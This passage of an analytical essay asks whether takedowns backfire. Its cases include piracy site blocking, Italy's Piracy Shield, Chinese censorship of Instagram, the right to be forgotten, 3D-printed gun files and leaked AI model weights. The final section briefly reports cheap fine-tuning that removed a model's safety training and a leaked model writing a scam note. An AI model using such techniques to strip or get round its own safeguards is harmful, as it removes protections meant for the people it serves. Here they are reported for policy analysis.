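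The same research group studied later waves of blocking in a 2024 working paper, described in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. India blocked 380 sites in December 2019 and 173 more in September 2020, and Brazil blocked 174 in July 2021. Visits to legal services rose after each wave, but in Brazil visits to pirate sites that had not been blocked also rose.

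| Action | Other pirate sites | Legal use |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011: one link site shut down | Users switched; total piracy fell 4.5% | No clear change |
| Worldwide, 2012: Megaupload shut down | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
| Britain, 2012: one torrent index blocked | Torrent visits rose | No lasting change |
| Britain, 2013: 19 sites blocked | File host visits fell, torrent visits didn't | Up 8% |
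| Britain, 2014: 53 sites blocked | Visits fell | Up 7–12% |
| Brazil, 2015: one link site shut down | Link site visits up 20% | Netflix visits up 6% |
| India, 2019: 380 sites blocked | No significant rise | Up 8.1% |
| India, 2020: 173 sites blocked | No significant rise | Up 3.1% |
| Brazil, 2021: 174 sites blocked | Visits rose | Up 5.2% |

The number of blocked sites hardly predicts the gain in legal use. Closing one site in Brazil increased legal use more than blocking 173 in India. The share of the piracy market each action cut off might be a better measure, since many of the 173 sites could have had almost no visitors.

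The legal alternatives may matter as much as the number of sites. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and was much better established by the later waves. In Brazil in 2015 it had more than 70% of the subscription video market. Germans in 2011 had no comparable service. In both cases where visits to legal sites did not rise, a good subscription service was missing or very new. Friction and a good substitute probably worked together here too, but these studies can't separate their effects.

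They also don't show how long the gains last. The British study covered only three months after each wave. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that he would like to follow people for longer, but that the samples shrink quickly when he asks for more months. TorrentFreak also mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites in which the effects of blocking faded, as the effects of the kino.to shutdown had.

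Most of the evidence that blocking many sites raises legal use comes from one research center at Carnegie Mellon University. The Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking around the world, has given the center several million dollars since 2012, recently about $1 million a year. The gifts come without conditions, and Danaher says the center guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. The center's researchers did publish the result about The Pirate Bay, which was unhelpful to the association. Still, it would be good for researchers without such funding to replicate the British result, especially over a longer period.

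### Football blocking in Italy and Spain

Sports leagues have pushed for blocking that works within minutes because a football match, unlike a film, loses most of its value when it ends. If a block arrives in time and delays a viewer by twenty minutes, they miss nearly half of the first half. The same delay is only a nuisance for someone watching a film.

Italy launched a system called Piracy Shield in early 2024. A copyright holder submits the address of an illegal stream, with evidence, and every internet provider in the country must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator that runs the system, checks the request first. The copyright holder can ask to block a domain name, such as example.com, or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Blocking an IP address is riskier because many unrelated websites can share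 one.

The blocks soon cut off legitimate sites by mistake. In February 2024 a block on one Cloudflare IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October a copyright holder reported a domain name that Google uses to run its services, and Italians lost access to Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses. For *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a list that someone had leaked online and described as random data. They checked it against lookup pages from AGCOM and an Italian internet provider and found that it was real. Providers blocked 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names between February 2024 and June 2025.

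The researchers then looked for legitimate websites that depended on something on the list and found 510 that were still wholly or partly blocked, including those of a convent, a car mechanic and an accountant. All but two used IP addresses on the list for hosting, email or other services, and just 131 addresses accounted for these cases. The true number is higher, since the researchers could not classify another 804 sites and could see only part of the internet. The list had also included an address that Telecom Italia used to show customers the page explaining that a site was blocked.

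Much of the damage came from blocks that outlasted the streams. Providers were still blocking 98.6% of the IP addresses in June 2025, although only about half of those addresses still responded. Pirates had often rented them temporarily, and hosting companies then rented them to someone else. A Portuguese hosting firm lost email contact with its Italian customers and got a new IP address from its supplier without learning why the old one had failed. On average, the affected sites had been on blocked addresses for about 320 days.

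Since a change in the law in October 2024, the owner of a blocked address has been able to ask AGCOM to unblock it, but has to find out about the block first. The change also extended the blocking duty to VPN services and to companies that run DNS, the system that looks up the IP address for a domain name. Of these, only Google's public DNS service seemed to have begun complying by mid-2025.

Pirates had several ways around the system. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names the researchers tracked, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new IP address that was not on the list. None of the blocks covered IPv6, a newer type of internet address, and about a quarter of the names used it at the time of the block or later. Websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons, so these figures don't prove evasion. The block on the name would still have stopped viewers who used their internet provider's DNS,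 but those who had switched to another DNS service could often have reached the stream.

It is unclear whether fewer Italians now watch pirated football. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* covered an early analysis suggesting that they might. TorrentFreak's later reporting was less encouraging. *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* described a limited effect on piracy and rising losses for sports broadcasters, and *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* covered figures that showed little sign of pirates starting to pay. AGCOM has pointed to the large number of blocked addresses as evidence of success, according to slides for a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body. But that number measures blocking activity, and it would also rise if pirates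 kept moving to new addresses.

In Spain, the football league LaLiga and the telecoms company Telefónica got a court order for similar blocking. LaLiga puts its losses from illegal streaming at about €200 million a year. Even with the court order, providers blocked legitimate websites that shared Cloudflare addresses with illegal streams. Sommese and colleagues don't say how many such sites were blocked in Spain. They found fewer complaints about France, where a regulator had to verify each request and every block had an end date. French legislators have since voted to allow immediate blocking as well.

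### Shadow libraries

Shadow libraries give away books and academic papers, mostly without permission. In 2015 a New York court ordered two of them, Sci-Hub and Library Genesis, to stop distributing papers that belonged to the publisher Elsevier. In 2017 the court awarded Elsevier $15 million. Both sites kept running. Sci-Hub's founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, lived outside the United States, and when the site lost a web address she moved it to another.

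A lawsuit in India had more effect on Sci-Hub, because Elbakyan decided to fight it. At the end of 2020 she promised the court in Delhi not to add new papers during the case, and for several years the site added few. Older papers stayed as easy to get, but researchers had to find most new ones elsewhere.

In November 2022 American authorities seized the web addresses of Z-Library, a large collection of pirated books, and police in Argentina arrested two Russians accused of running it. Activists who had already copied much of the collection opened Anna's Archive, a search engine for several shadow libraries, that same month. By the end of 2024, internet providers in Italy, the Netherlands and Britain were under orders to block Anna's Archive. In January 2026, after Spotify and the major record companies sued it for copying Spotify's music, the site lost its .org address but continued at others.

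Anna's Archive is harder to erase than kino.to was because it also distributes its collection as torrents and publishes the site's code. Anyone with enough disk space can keep a copy and open a replacement. Few readers would do that, since they want one book and the torrents can run to terabytes. If all of the site's addresses disappeared, the books would survive, but most readers would have to wait for someone else to build a searchable replacement.

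## Online censorship and how often it backfires

The best measurements of backfire come from bans on websites, accounts and posts rather than single files. Researchers can look up a website's traffic or the number of searches for a name, but nobody counted how many people ran DeCSS before and after the lawsuits. The results apply only partly to files, because people still have a program they downloaded before a ban but lose access to a website as soon as a government blocks it.

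### Instagram in China

On September 26, 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began a sit-in over changes to the electoral system. Three days later the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, reportedly because photographs of police using tear gas were circulating on the app. From then on, people on the mainland needed a VPN to use Instagram.

Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected 419,279 location-tagged posts from that September and October. After the block, a post tagged in mainland China must have come through a VPN. On an average day before the block, 6,368 people in the sample posted from the mainland. Afterwards 3,376 did, or 53% as many. Some of the rest may have been posting less often, but most had probably stopped.

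China's block of Instagram did not cause a Streisand effect, since the app lost users and gained no new ones. But VPN use grew. An app called VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on September 28 to the sixth the next day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram. That range depends on guesses about how many users tag their posts, and some of these people already had VPNs.

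A VPN that lets people reach Instagram also lets them reach other blocked sites. On the day China blocked Instagram, the number of people on the mainland opening Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600%, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use didn't jump in Hong Kong, where people had more reason to follow the protests, so the protests can't easily explain the rise. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose sharply, though some of the readers may have been outside China.

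Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" and attribute it to habit rather than outrage. The people who stayed on Instagram had been getting more likes and comments than those who left. Nearly 80% of the first accounts that new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, and only 1% of their first ten tweets were about Hong Kong politics. These findings are good evidence that most new Twitter users had not come for the politics, but weaker evidence against anger, because the heaviest Instagram users would also have been the most annoyed to lose it.

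Some of the people who joined Twitter in the week of the Instagram block did become interested in politics. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Chinese-language Twitter users who mentioned him had joined. About three times as many had joined in the week of the block as in an average week just before it. But total sign-ups had risen about six-fold, so people who joined that week were only about half as likely to mention him three years later as those who had joined just before the block.

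### Free access without a habit

If millions of people would install a VPN to keep looking at photographs, many more might use a free one to read banned news. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this. In late 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get around censorship. They gave about two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month.

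Among students who received only a subscription to a tool for bypassing censorship, 55% activated it. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Students who kept using the bypassing tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost none of it on the foreign news sites that China blocked.

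Chen and Yang also tried to get some of the students to read foreign news. Two months of newsletters about blocked news sites made little difference. Then they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to four quizzes, with the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students started visiting the site and kept visiting after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of this group paid to renew it. The students seem to have underestimated how much they would value the news until they had read some. Fear of the government probably wasn't what had kept them away, since $2.50 would hardly have overcome it.

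The two studies are fairly compatible. Instagram's users had lost an app they opened every day and could get it back with a VPN, while the students didn't miss the *New York Times* because they hadn't been reading it. Chen and Yang had also excluded the students who wanted uncensored access enough to arrange it themselves.

One incident during the experiment did look like a Streisand effect. In April 2016 China blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders, and some students who noticed the block spent much more time on the magazine's site. They presumably already had a tool for bypassing censorship, so the block gave them a reason to read the magazine without making it harder to reach.

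### Sudden and gradual restrictions

Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects to be strongest when a ban is sudden, when the banned thing has no good substitute, and when people who get around the ban are unlikely to be punished. All three were true of Instagram. China had treated Google differently, slowing it down for years before blocking it outright in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned people off Google without ever creating an urgent need for a VPN.

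That is plausible, but comparing Google with Instagram doesn't show how much the speed of the ban mattered, because people who gave up on Google could use Baidu, while Instagram had no clear Chinese equivalent. A government responding to a protest may also have no time to block a site gradually. If the aim was to keep pictures of tear gas off phones in mainland China that week, cutting off half of Instagram's users there at once may have been worth a rise in VPN use. The government could also act against the VPNs later. Users began reporting trouble with them that November, and the disruption got worse in January 2015.

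Platforms can also restrict content quietly. YouTube stopped recommending some conspiracy videos but left them up for anyone who had the link. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain et al., 2020) found that people then shared such videos less on other sites and mainstream news more. The rise in news sharing makes it less likely that people were just sharing fewer YouTube videos overall.

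Buntain et al. warn that deleting popular videos is more likely to backfire, because their creators can tell followers that they have been censored. Their example is *Plandemic*, a conspiracy video about Covid-19 that YouTube removed on May 5, 2020. Links to the original fell the next day, but people uploaded new copies to YouTube and shared the video from another site, BitChute. This shows displacement, but it would be a backfire only if the new copies drew more viewers than the original would have if YouTube had left it up, which is much harder to find out.

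### How long the attention lasts

When Cloudflare stopped protecting the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022, searches and visits surged for only a few days. The headlines had drawn curious visitors, as they had with kino.to, but these visitors didn't join in. According to *No Easy Way Out*, posting fell by about 20% right after Cloudflare withdrew, while the forum was still online at another address.

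Other companies then dropped the forum too. It was completely offline from September 19 to 26 and again from October 23 to 29. Its members moved to the messaging service Telegram, and on some days in October and November they wrote more messages on the two platforms combined than they had on the forum before the bans. But most of them went back to the forum whenever it reopened, and activity in the Telegram groups fell.

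By the end of December the forum had stabilized at about half its earlier traffic, posts and active users. Roughly 87% of its casual users had left, but half of its core members had stayed. That is a poor result if the aim was to stop the harassment, since the core members were probably the most committed to it. The campaigners had mostly moved on by then. Their tweets fell from nearly 900 on the busiest day in August to fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later.

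The decline is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the study has no formal comparison group. Kiwi Farms had grown for most of a decade, and activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, hardly changed over the same months. It is less clear which company's withdrawal caused the decline, or how much of it came from the attacks that repeatedly knocked the forum offline. The data stop at the end of 2022, so they can't show whether the lost users came back.

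In the 165 influencer bans that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, searches for the influencers rose in the month of the ban, then fell month after month until they were well below the level predicted from the comparison group. Attention had already started to climb in the month before the ban, probably because whatever got the influencer banned was also in the news. Some of what looks like a Streisand effect may therefore be interest in the original controversy.

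### YouTube in Pakistan and Turkey

Nabi (2014), in *Resistance Censorship is Futile*, makes the much stronger claim that state censorship both fails to restrict access and makes the banned material popular. Pakistan blocked YouTube in September 2012 over the film *Innocence of Muslims* and was still blocking it when Nabi wrote. Turkey blocked YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010, and again for about three months in 2014 after someone leaked recordings of government officials.

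To see whether people had stopped using YouTube, Nabi looked up its national rankings from Alexa, which estimated traffic using data from people who had installed its browser toolbar. Alexa no longer published its old rankings, so he used copies of its pages that the Internet Archive happened to have saved.

| | Before the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from 2012 | 4th (September 2011) | 9th (May 2013), 11th (July 2014) |
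| Turkey, 2008–2010 | No data | 8th (April 2009), 5th (February 2010) |
| Turkey, 2014 | 3rd (November 2013) | 4th (June 2014) |

Nabi concludes that the bans did not affect YouTube's ranking. That is reasonable for Turkey in 2014, but in Pakistan YouTube fell from fourth place to eleventh. Since the most popular sites usually get far more traffic than those a few places below them, its audience there could have shrunk a lot. But Alexa may have counted Pakistanis using VPNs as visitors from other countries, which would exaggerate the fall. Nabi acknowledges that the gaps in the data are too wide to tell what happened throughout the bans.

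His evidence that bans made material popular comes mostly from Google searches. In Pakistan, searches for *Fitna*, a Dutch film critical of Islam, rose after the government briefly blocked YouTube in February 2008. But only the film's trailer was out by then, and its full release online in late March would have raised searches anyway. In Turkey, searches for Haramzadeler, a Twitter account that leaked recordings about government corruption, peaked after the government blocked the audio site SoundCloud in January 2014. The leaks were a major scandal, so it is hard to tell how much of that interest came from the ban.

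In two other cases, the upload and the ban came so close together that Nabi couldn't tell them apart in weekly data. He found viewing figures for only one banned video, a recording said to be of Turkey's prime minister, and its views jumped in the month of the Twitter and YouTube bans. His most convincing result is that searches for VPNs and similar tools rose around the bans in both countries, which fits what happened in China.

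### How many removals backfire?

No study settles how often online censorship backfires. Answering that would take a random sample of removals, including those nobody heard about, and a record of how much attention each target got before and after. The nearest thing to such a study comes from Europe's "right to be forgotten". Since a court ruling in May 2014, people in the European Union have been able to ask search engines to drop certain pages from the results for their names, though the pages themselves stay online.

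Some requests to delist pages from Google have backfired badly. In 2021 the businessman Seán Quinn tried to have Google delist newspaper articles about his bankruptcy and his family's lavish life before it, and the attempt got widespread coverage (O'Dell 2021). *Three years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2018) counted 2.4 million web addresses that people had asked Google to delist in about three and a half years. It analyzed who had made the requests and which sites they had targeted, but not how many requests had backfired.

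In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) looked directly for backfires. When Google delists a page, it notifies the website, and four British news organizations responded by publishing lists of the affected links, which totaled 283 by December 2015. The researchers identified 80 people who had requested the delistings, then compared how often people searched for or tweeted their names in the two months before and after the lists came out.

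| | People with data | More attention afterwards | Less attention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Tweets | 44 | 20 | 24 |

If the lists had no effect, chance alone would make about half of the names more popular and half less, which matches these results. The increases in tweets were larger on average than the decreases, so a few people may have suffered, although Xue and colleagues say this could also be random noise. The other 58 people had too few searches for Google to report figures. Most of them were probably obscure both before and after the lists came out.

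This sample probably overstates how often delisting backfires, because a news organization had drawn attention to every link in it. Google had removed roughly 645,000 links by May 2016, about 2,300 for each one on the news organizations' lists. However, the lists did not include the names of those who had complained, and Xue and colleagues think naming people might have caused a much stronger effect.

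Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also started from a list of bans, collected from Reddit posts. Bans that people discuss on Reddit should be more likely than most to backfire, yet attention fell on average. It fell much further for the best-known third of the influencers, whose Wikipedia pages had averaged about 13,000 views a day, than for the rest, whose pages had averaged about 100. This fits the idea that publicity brings little extra attention to someone who is already famous. But the researchers had to leave out people with too few searches to measure reliably, who are the people a ban is most likely to make better known, and some individual bans may have backfired even though attention fell on average.

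Removing whole groups has had mixed results but has not usually backfired. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) found that after Facebook removed members of six hate organizations, the organizations' audiences on average viewed and posted less hateful content. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, and Parler's users then spent more time on similar sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* found no significant fall in their total activity on such sites, so the ban mostly moved them elsewhere.

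The clearest average increase is the 12% rise in library loans of the most often banned books in the United States, and less publicized bans may have had a smaller effect. Among the bans that researchers have measured, a lasting rise in use seems to be the exception, though nobody can yet say what percentage of bans cause one. It is most likely when the target is obscure and the ban doesn't make it much harder to get.

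## Files for printing guns, 2013–2026

A 3D printer follows a digital design to build an object in thin layers of plastic or another material. A ban on gun designs is meant to prevent shootings rather than lost sales, so one surviving copy that reaches a dangerous person matters more than a surviving copy of a film would.

In 2012 Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, founded Defense Distributed to develop guns that people could print at home. After the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, that December, the printer company MakerBot removed gun parts from Thingiverse, its site for sharing designs. Defense Distributed opened its own site for the removed files, and AIwire (2013) reported that the group released its first complete gun there.

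### The Liberator

The gun was the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Defense Distributed posted the files on May 5, 2013. Three days later the State Department demanded that it take them down, along with nine other designs, according to the law journal article *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. In the department's view, posting the files could amount to exporting technical data about a weapon without a license. The same export rules had covered encryption software until 1996. Wilson complied but, as Motherboard reported, told Forbes that removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard".

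People had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in the first two days, according to a Defense Distributed count cited in Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun*. International Business Times reported that the group's site had 540,000 visitors in the same two days and that a video introducing the gun had nearly 3 million views within a week. Someone had also uploaded the files to a large torrent site, where the State Department's letter had no effect.

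The 100,000 downloads came before the takedown, so they are not evidence that it backfired. NPR's reporters were reading a Forbes story about the downloads when the group announced that its site had gone offline, according to WRVO's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013). The order brought more headlines, but the Liberator was already world news, and there is no comparable count of later downloads from other sites.

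### From the State Department to the states

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, arguing among other things that the order violated its right to free speech. It failed to get permission to publish while the case went on, but the government settled in June 2018, agreeing to let Defense Distributed post the files and to change the export rules. The settlement became public in July.

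The files went back up in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on July 31 Judge Robert Lasnik suspended the government's permission to post them. Gun-rights groups put the files on a new website the same day. Defense Distributed took its own copies offline but sold them by mail on USB drives and memory cards until November. The export rules restricted posting the files on the internet, where foreigners could get them, but not mailing them to Americans.

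Lasnik struck down the government's permission in November 2019. Two months later the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. Under the new rules, anyone posting a file that a printer could use directly to make a gun would still need a license. The states thought the rules were too weak, and Lasnik kept the files under State Department control. In April 2021 an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Philip Karn had lost his case over encryption on a disk for much the same reason.

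In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give files for printing guns or gun parts to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed returned to the internet in 2020 with a screening system that turns away foreigners and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms license.

Defense Distributed also challenged the New Jersey law and lost in February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion, reprinted in the group's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), holds that the First Amendment covers code only when someone uses it to express ideas. She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score that had helped Peter Junger win his encryption case, because code can do things that communicate nothing. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that the Constitution doesn't protect kicking someone in the shins, even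 though the kick communicates the idea of kicking.

The ruling doesn't mean that every gun file is unprotected (The Firearm Blog: *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). Defense Distributed had not explained what its files expressed, and it declined the trial court's offer to let it add details. In August 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In September, the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

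A few places go further and punish people for having the files. New South Wales in Australia has made possession a crime, and an English court has convicted a man for it.

### Making printers refuse

In May 2026 New York passed the first law aimed at the printers themselves. According to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), software would compare every design sent to a printer with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. A panel of experts will set the standards, and the requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready. California passed a similar law in September. According to Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026), that law exempts existing printers, and its main requirement can't take effect until ASTM, a standards organization, has acted.

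A company that sells shape-matching software told the Associated Press that the technology is ready. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation but said "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print them elsewhere. Stricter matching would also block more harmless parts. Stevenson, a trade blogger, calls reliable detection basically impossible in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws* (2026).

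These laws, like the revocation of the HD DVD key, would work without anyone having to find every copy. But AACS LA could stop old players from opening new discs, while the more than 3 million existing printers will still accept new gun designs, so even if the software works well, it will take years to make much difference.

### How many printed guns police find

Official American figures cover all privately made guns, often called ghost guns because they have no serial numbers. Police recovered and reported about 1,600 of them to the federal firearms agency, ATF, in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. In its report, the agency says that criminals are using printed guns more often, but it does not say how many of the recovered guns were printed.

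Many homemade guns didn't come from a printer. The first ones that police recovered from crimes were typically pistols built from kits, according to the ATF report quoted in ASIS International's *ATF Analysis Firearms Trafficking*. People could buy these kits, which contained an unfinished frame and the other parts, without a background check. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates that homemade guns went from almost nothing before 2015 to about 20% of the crime guns recovered in California in 2021. The estimate relies on guns with no identifiable maker, and some of the increase may come from a 2019 law that required owners to register homemade guns.

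In 2022 federal regulators and California began requiring serial numbers and background checks for many kits. In 2025, 37% fewer ghost guns were recovered as crime guns in California than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Controls on kits probably contributed, since a kit is a physical product with a seller. But gun crime was falling too, with 19% fewer firearm homicides in 2025 than in 2024. The ghost gun total also combines kit-built and printed guns, so the number of printed guns could have risen even as the total fell.

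Conversion parts make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. ATF reports that the number recovered in crimes rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023. People can print these parts or buy metal ones, so this figure doesn't measure printing either.

*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the best count of printed guns. Its search of news stories, police announcements and social media found 186 cases worldwide between 2014 and August 2023. There were fewer than ten cases a year until 2020, and the number rose sharply from 2021. An earlier study, *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023), counted the designs on openly accessible websites.

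| Type of gun | Design listings found online, 2021–2023 | Cases, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully printed, like the Liberator | 270 | 14 |
| Hybrid: mostly printed, with unregulated metal parts | About 320 | 64 |
| Printed frame or receiver with factory-made gun parts | 1,544 | 87 |

Some cases involved more than one type, and others involved only conversion parts or guns of unknown type. The online listings include many duplicates and designs that differ only in decoration.

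In nearly ten years, the researchers found one case involving a fully printed gun for about every 7,000 downloads of the Liberator in its first two days. The true number of guns is certainly higher, since police don't find every gun or announce every seizure. Still, most people who downloaded the files in 2013 probably never printed anything.

Most of the 186 cases were seizures, and only eight involved someone firing a printed gun or a gun with printed parts. The type was known in five of those eight, and all five involved conversion parts, printed frames or a hybrid. Some recoveries are weak evidence of crime. One person claimed to have earned $21,000 in gift cards by printing guns and parts from about $50 of material and handing them in at a police buyback. But police say a printed gun was probably used to kill the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024.

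### What people needed besides the file

The files for the Liberator never became hard to find. Schaufelbühl and Szwed's team found over 70 listings for the pistol and its variants across more than ten places online. Collections that hosts deleted often reappeared elsewhere. So a lack of files can't explain why printed guns were scarce before 2021.

One reason was that the early designs worked badly. A plastic gun has trouble withstanding the pressure of a shot, and some early ones exploded. The type of printer mattered too. In one forensic study, researchers printed Liberators on a type hobbyists consider unsuitable for guns. Parts started breaking during assembly, and none of the guns could fire. *Printing Insecurity?*, an early article on the security risks, suggested that printed guns might only be a curiosity for collectors, and noted that nobody could print working ammunition from plastic.

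Printers were also rare. An estimated 30,000 existed worldwide in 2012, about a hundredth of today's number. Schaufelbühl and Florquin's team identified 106 printers in the cases they studied, and 52 were from a single inexpensive series. Users also had to know how to set up the printer and assemble the parts. Designers gradually made this easier by having volunteers test their designs before release and by writing manuals, some dozens of pages long.

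More reliable guns needed metal parts, and each country's laws affected which guns people made. American federal law regulates only the frame or receiver, so an American with a printed one could legally buy the rest. Most cases with printed frames were in the United States. Many European countries also control barrels and other important parts, and hybrids were more common there. Controls on parts seem to have pushed people toward designs that avoided those parts, a kind of displacement, though these designs were usually less reliable than guns built with factory parts.

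Demand for printed guns is also higher where ordinary guns are hard to buy. Canada and Australia have much stricter gun laws than the United States, and Canada had about five times as many printed-gun cases per person, while Australia had nearly three times as many. The comparison is rough because police forces differ in how many of their seizures they announce.

### Better designs or more publicity?

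Case counts are fairly strong evidence that better designs did more than publicity to lead people to print guns. Cases stayed in single digits after two bursts of publicity, the Liberator's release in 2013 and the settlement and lawsuits that put it back in the news in 2018. They began to rise in 2021, a year after designers released a much more reliable hybrid that didn't need regulated parts. That design and its variants appeared in 46 of the 64 hybrid cases.

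Cheaper printers must have helped too, but printers had been spreading for years, so they don't explain such a sudden jump. Part of the jump may not be real. Police began publishing more reports on printed guns around 2021, and the researchers only started collecting cases that February. Reports from earlier years would have been easier to miss, especially if the pages had disappeared by then.

Publicity may still have had a slower effect by attracting designers. Schaufelbühl and Szwed's team credits the Liberator's release with prompting many new designs around the world. By early 2023 the main discussion forum had about 74,000 members, and a few people with the right skills could improve a design for everyone else. But people were already sharing gun parts on Thingiverse in 2012, so a community of designers would probably have formed without the Liberator. It would be even harder to work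 out how many designers joined because of the State Department's order rather than the gun.

The order kept Defense Distributed from running an open download site for most of the next seven years. This probably had little effect on the number of guns printed, because the files were available elsewhere and the designs of that period were poor. The group might have produced better designs sooner if it had been free to publish them, but other people eventually produced them.

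Rules on mainstream platforms probably did more to limit the files' reach. Between 2021 and 2023 the researchers found only one gun design on Thingiverse, which the site later removed, so someone browsing there for toys or shelf brackets was unlikely to come across one. YouTube and Reddit also restricted the subject, but committed designers moved to less strict sites and kept working.

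## Leaks of AI model weights and code, 2022–2026

AI model weights are useless without a computer that can run them, just as a gun design is useless without a 3D printer, but many people already own a computer that can run a small model. Between 2022 and 2024, weights of models from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral leaked. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code, but not the weights of the models behind it.

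### What people can do with the weights

A hosted service such as ChatGPT runs its model on the company's servers, so the company can log conversations, refuse requests, close accounts, fix a flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over a copy of the weights that someone runs on their own machine.

Someone who has a model's weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This takes far less computing than the original training. In 2023, Pranav Gade and three colleagues spent less than $200 on fine-tuning that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model Meta had published. The model kept most of its general abilities.

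In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak of its language model LLaMA. Their letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023) said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a swindler pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is a little unfair because Meta hadn't trained LLaMA to refuse such requests, so it would have written the note even on Meta's own servers. The senators' stronger argument was that a company can update a model it hosts centrally in response to abuse, while a model like LLaMA, once public, stays available to criminals.

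How much hardware a person needs depends mostly on the model's size. LLaMA came in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and each weight normally took up two bytes. The largest version therefore needed

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB

of memory, several times what the best home graphics cards had in 2023. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits, at some cost in quality. At four bits, or half a byte, the largest version needs about 33 GB and the smallest about 3.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

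### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial license. On March 3, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and they were soon available through several torrents, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. The leaker had probably received the weights from Meta or from someone Meta had approved.

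Meta's LLaMA model leaked a week after Meta released it to approved researchers. Giving a file to many people makes a leak likely even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. To use invented numbers, if Meta had approved 1,000 researchers and each had a 1 in 300 chance of leaking the file, the chance of no leak would be (299/300)^1000, or about 3.5%.

Programmers built a lot on the model in the next four weeks:

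| 2023 | Project | What its makers did |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, got quantized LLaMA running on a laptop |
| March 13 | Alpaca | A Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions, for under $600 |
| Mid-March | Alpaca-LoRA | Eric Wang, a programmer, repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning within hours on one home graphics card |
| Late March | GPT4All | The company Nomic AI released a chatbot that people could run at home |
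| March 30 | Vicuna | A team from several universities fine-tuned the 13-billion version on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, for about $300 |

Something like Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak, because university researchers could apply to Meta for the weights. But llama.cpp would have had far fewer users. The senators listed some uses outside research, including a program that wrote Tinder profiles and chatted with matches.

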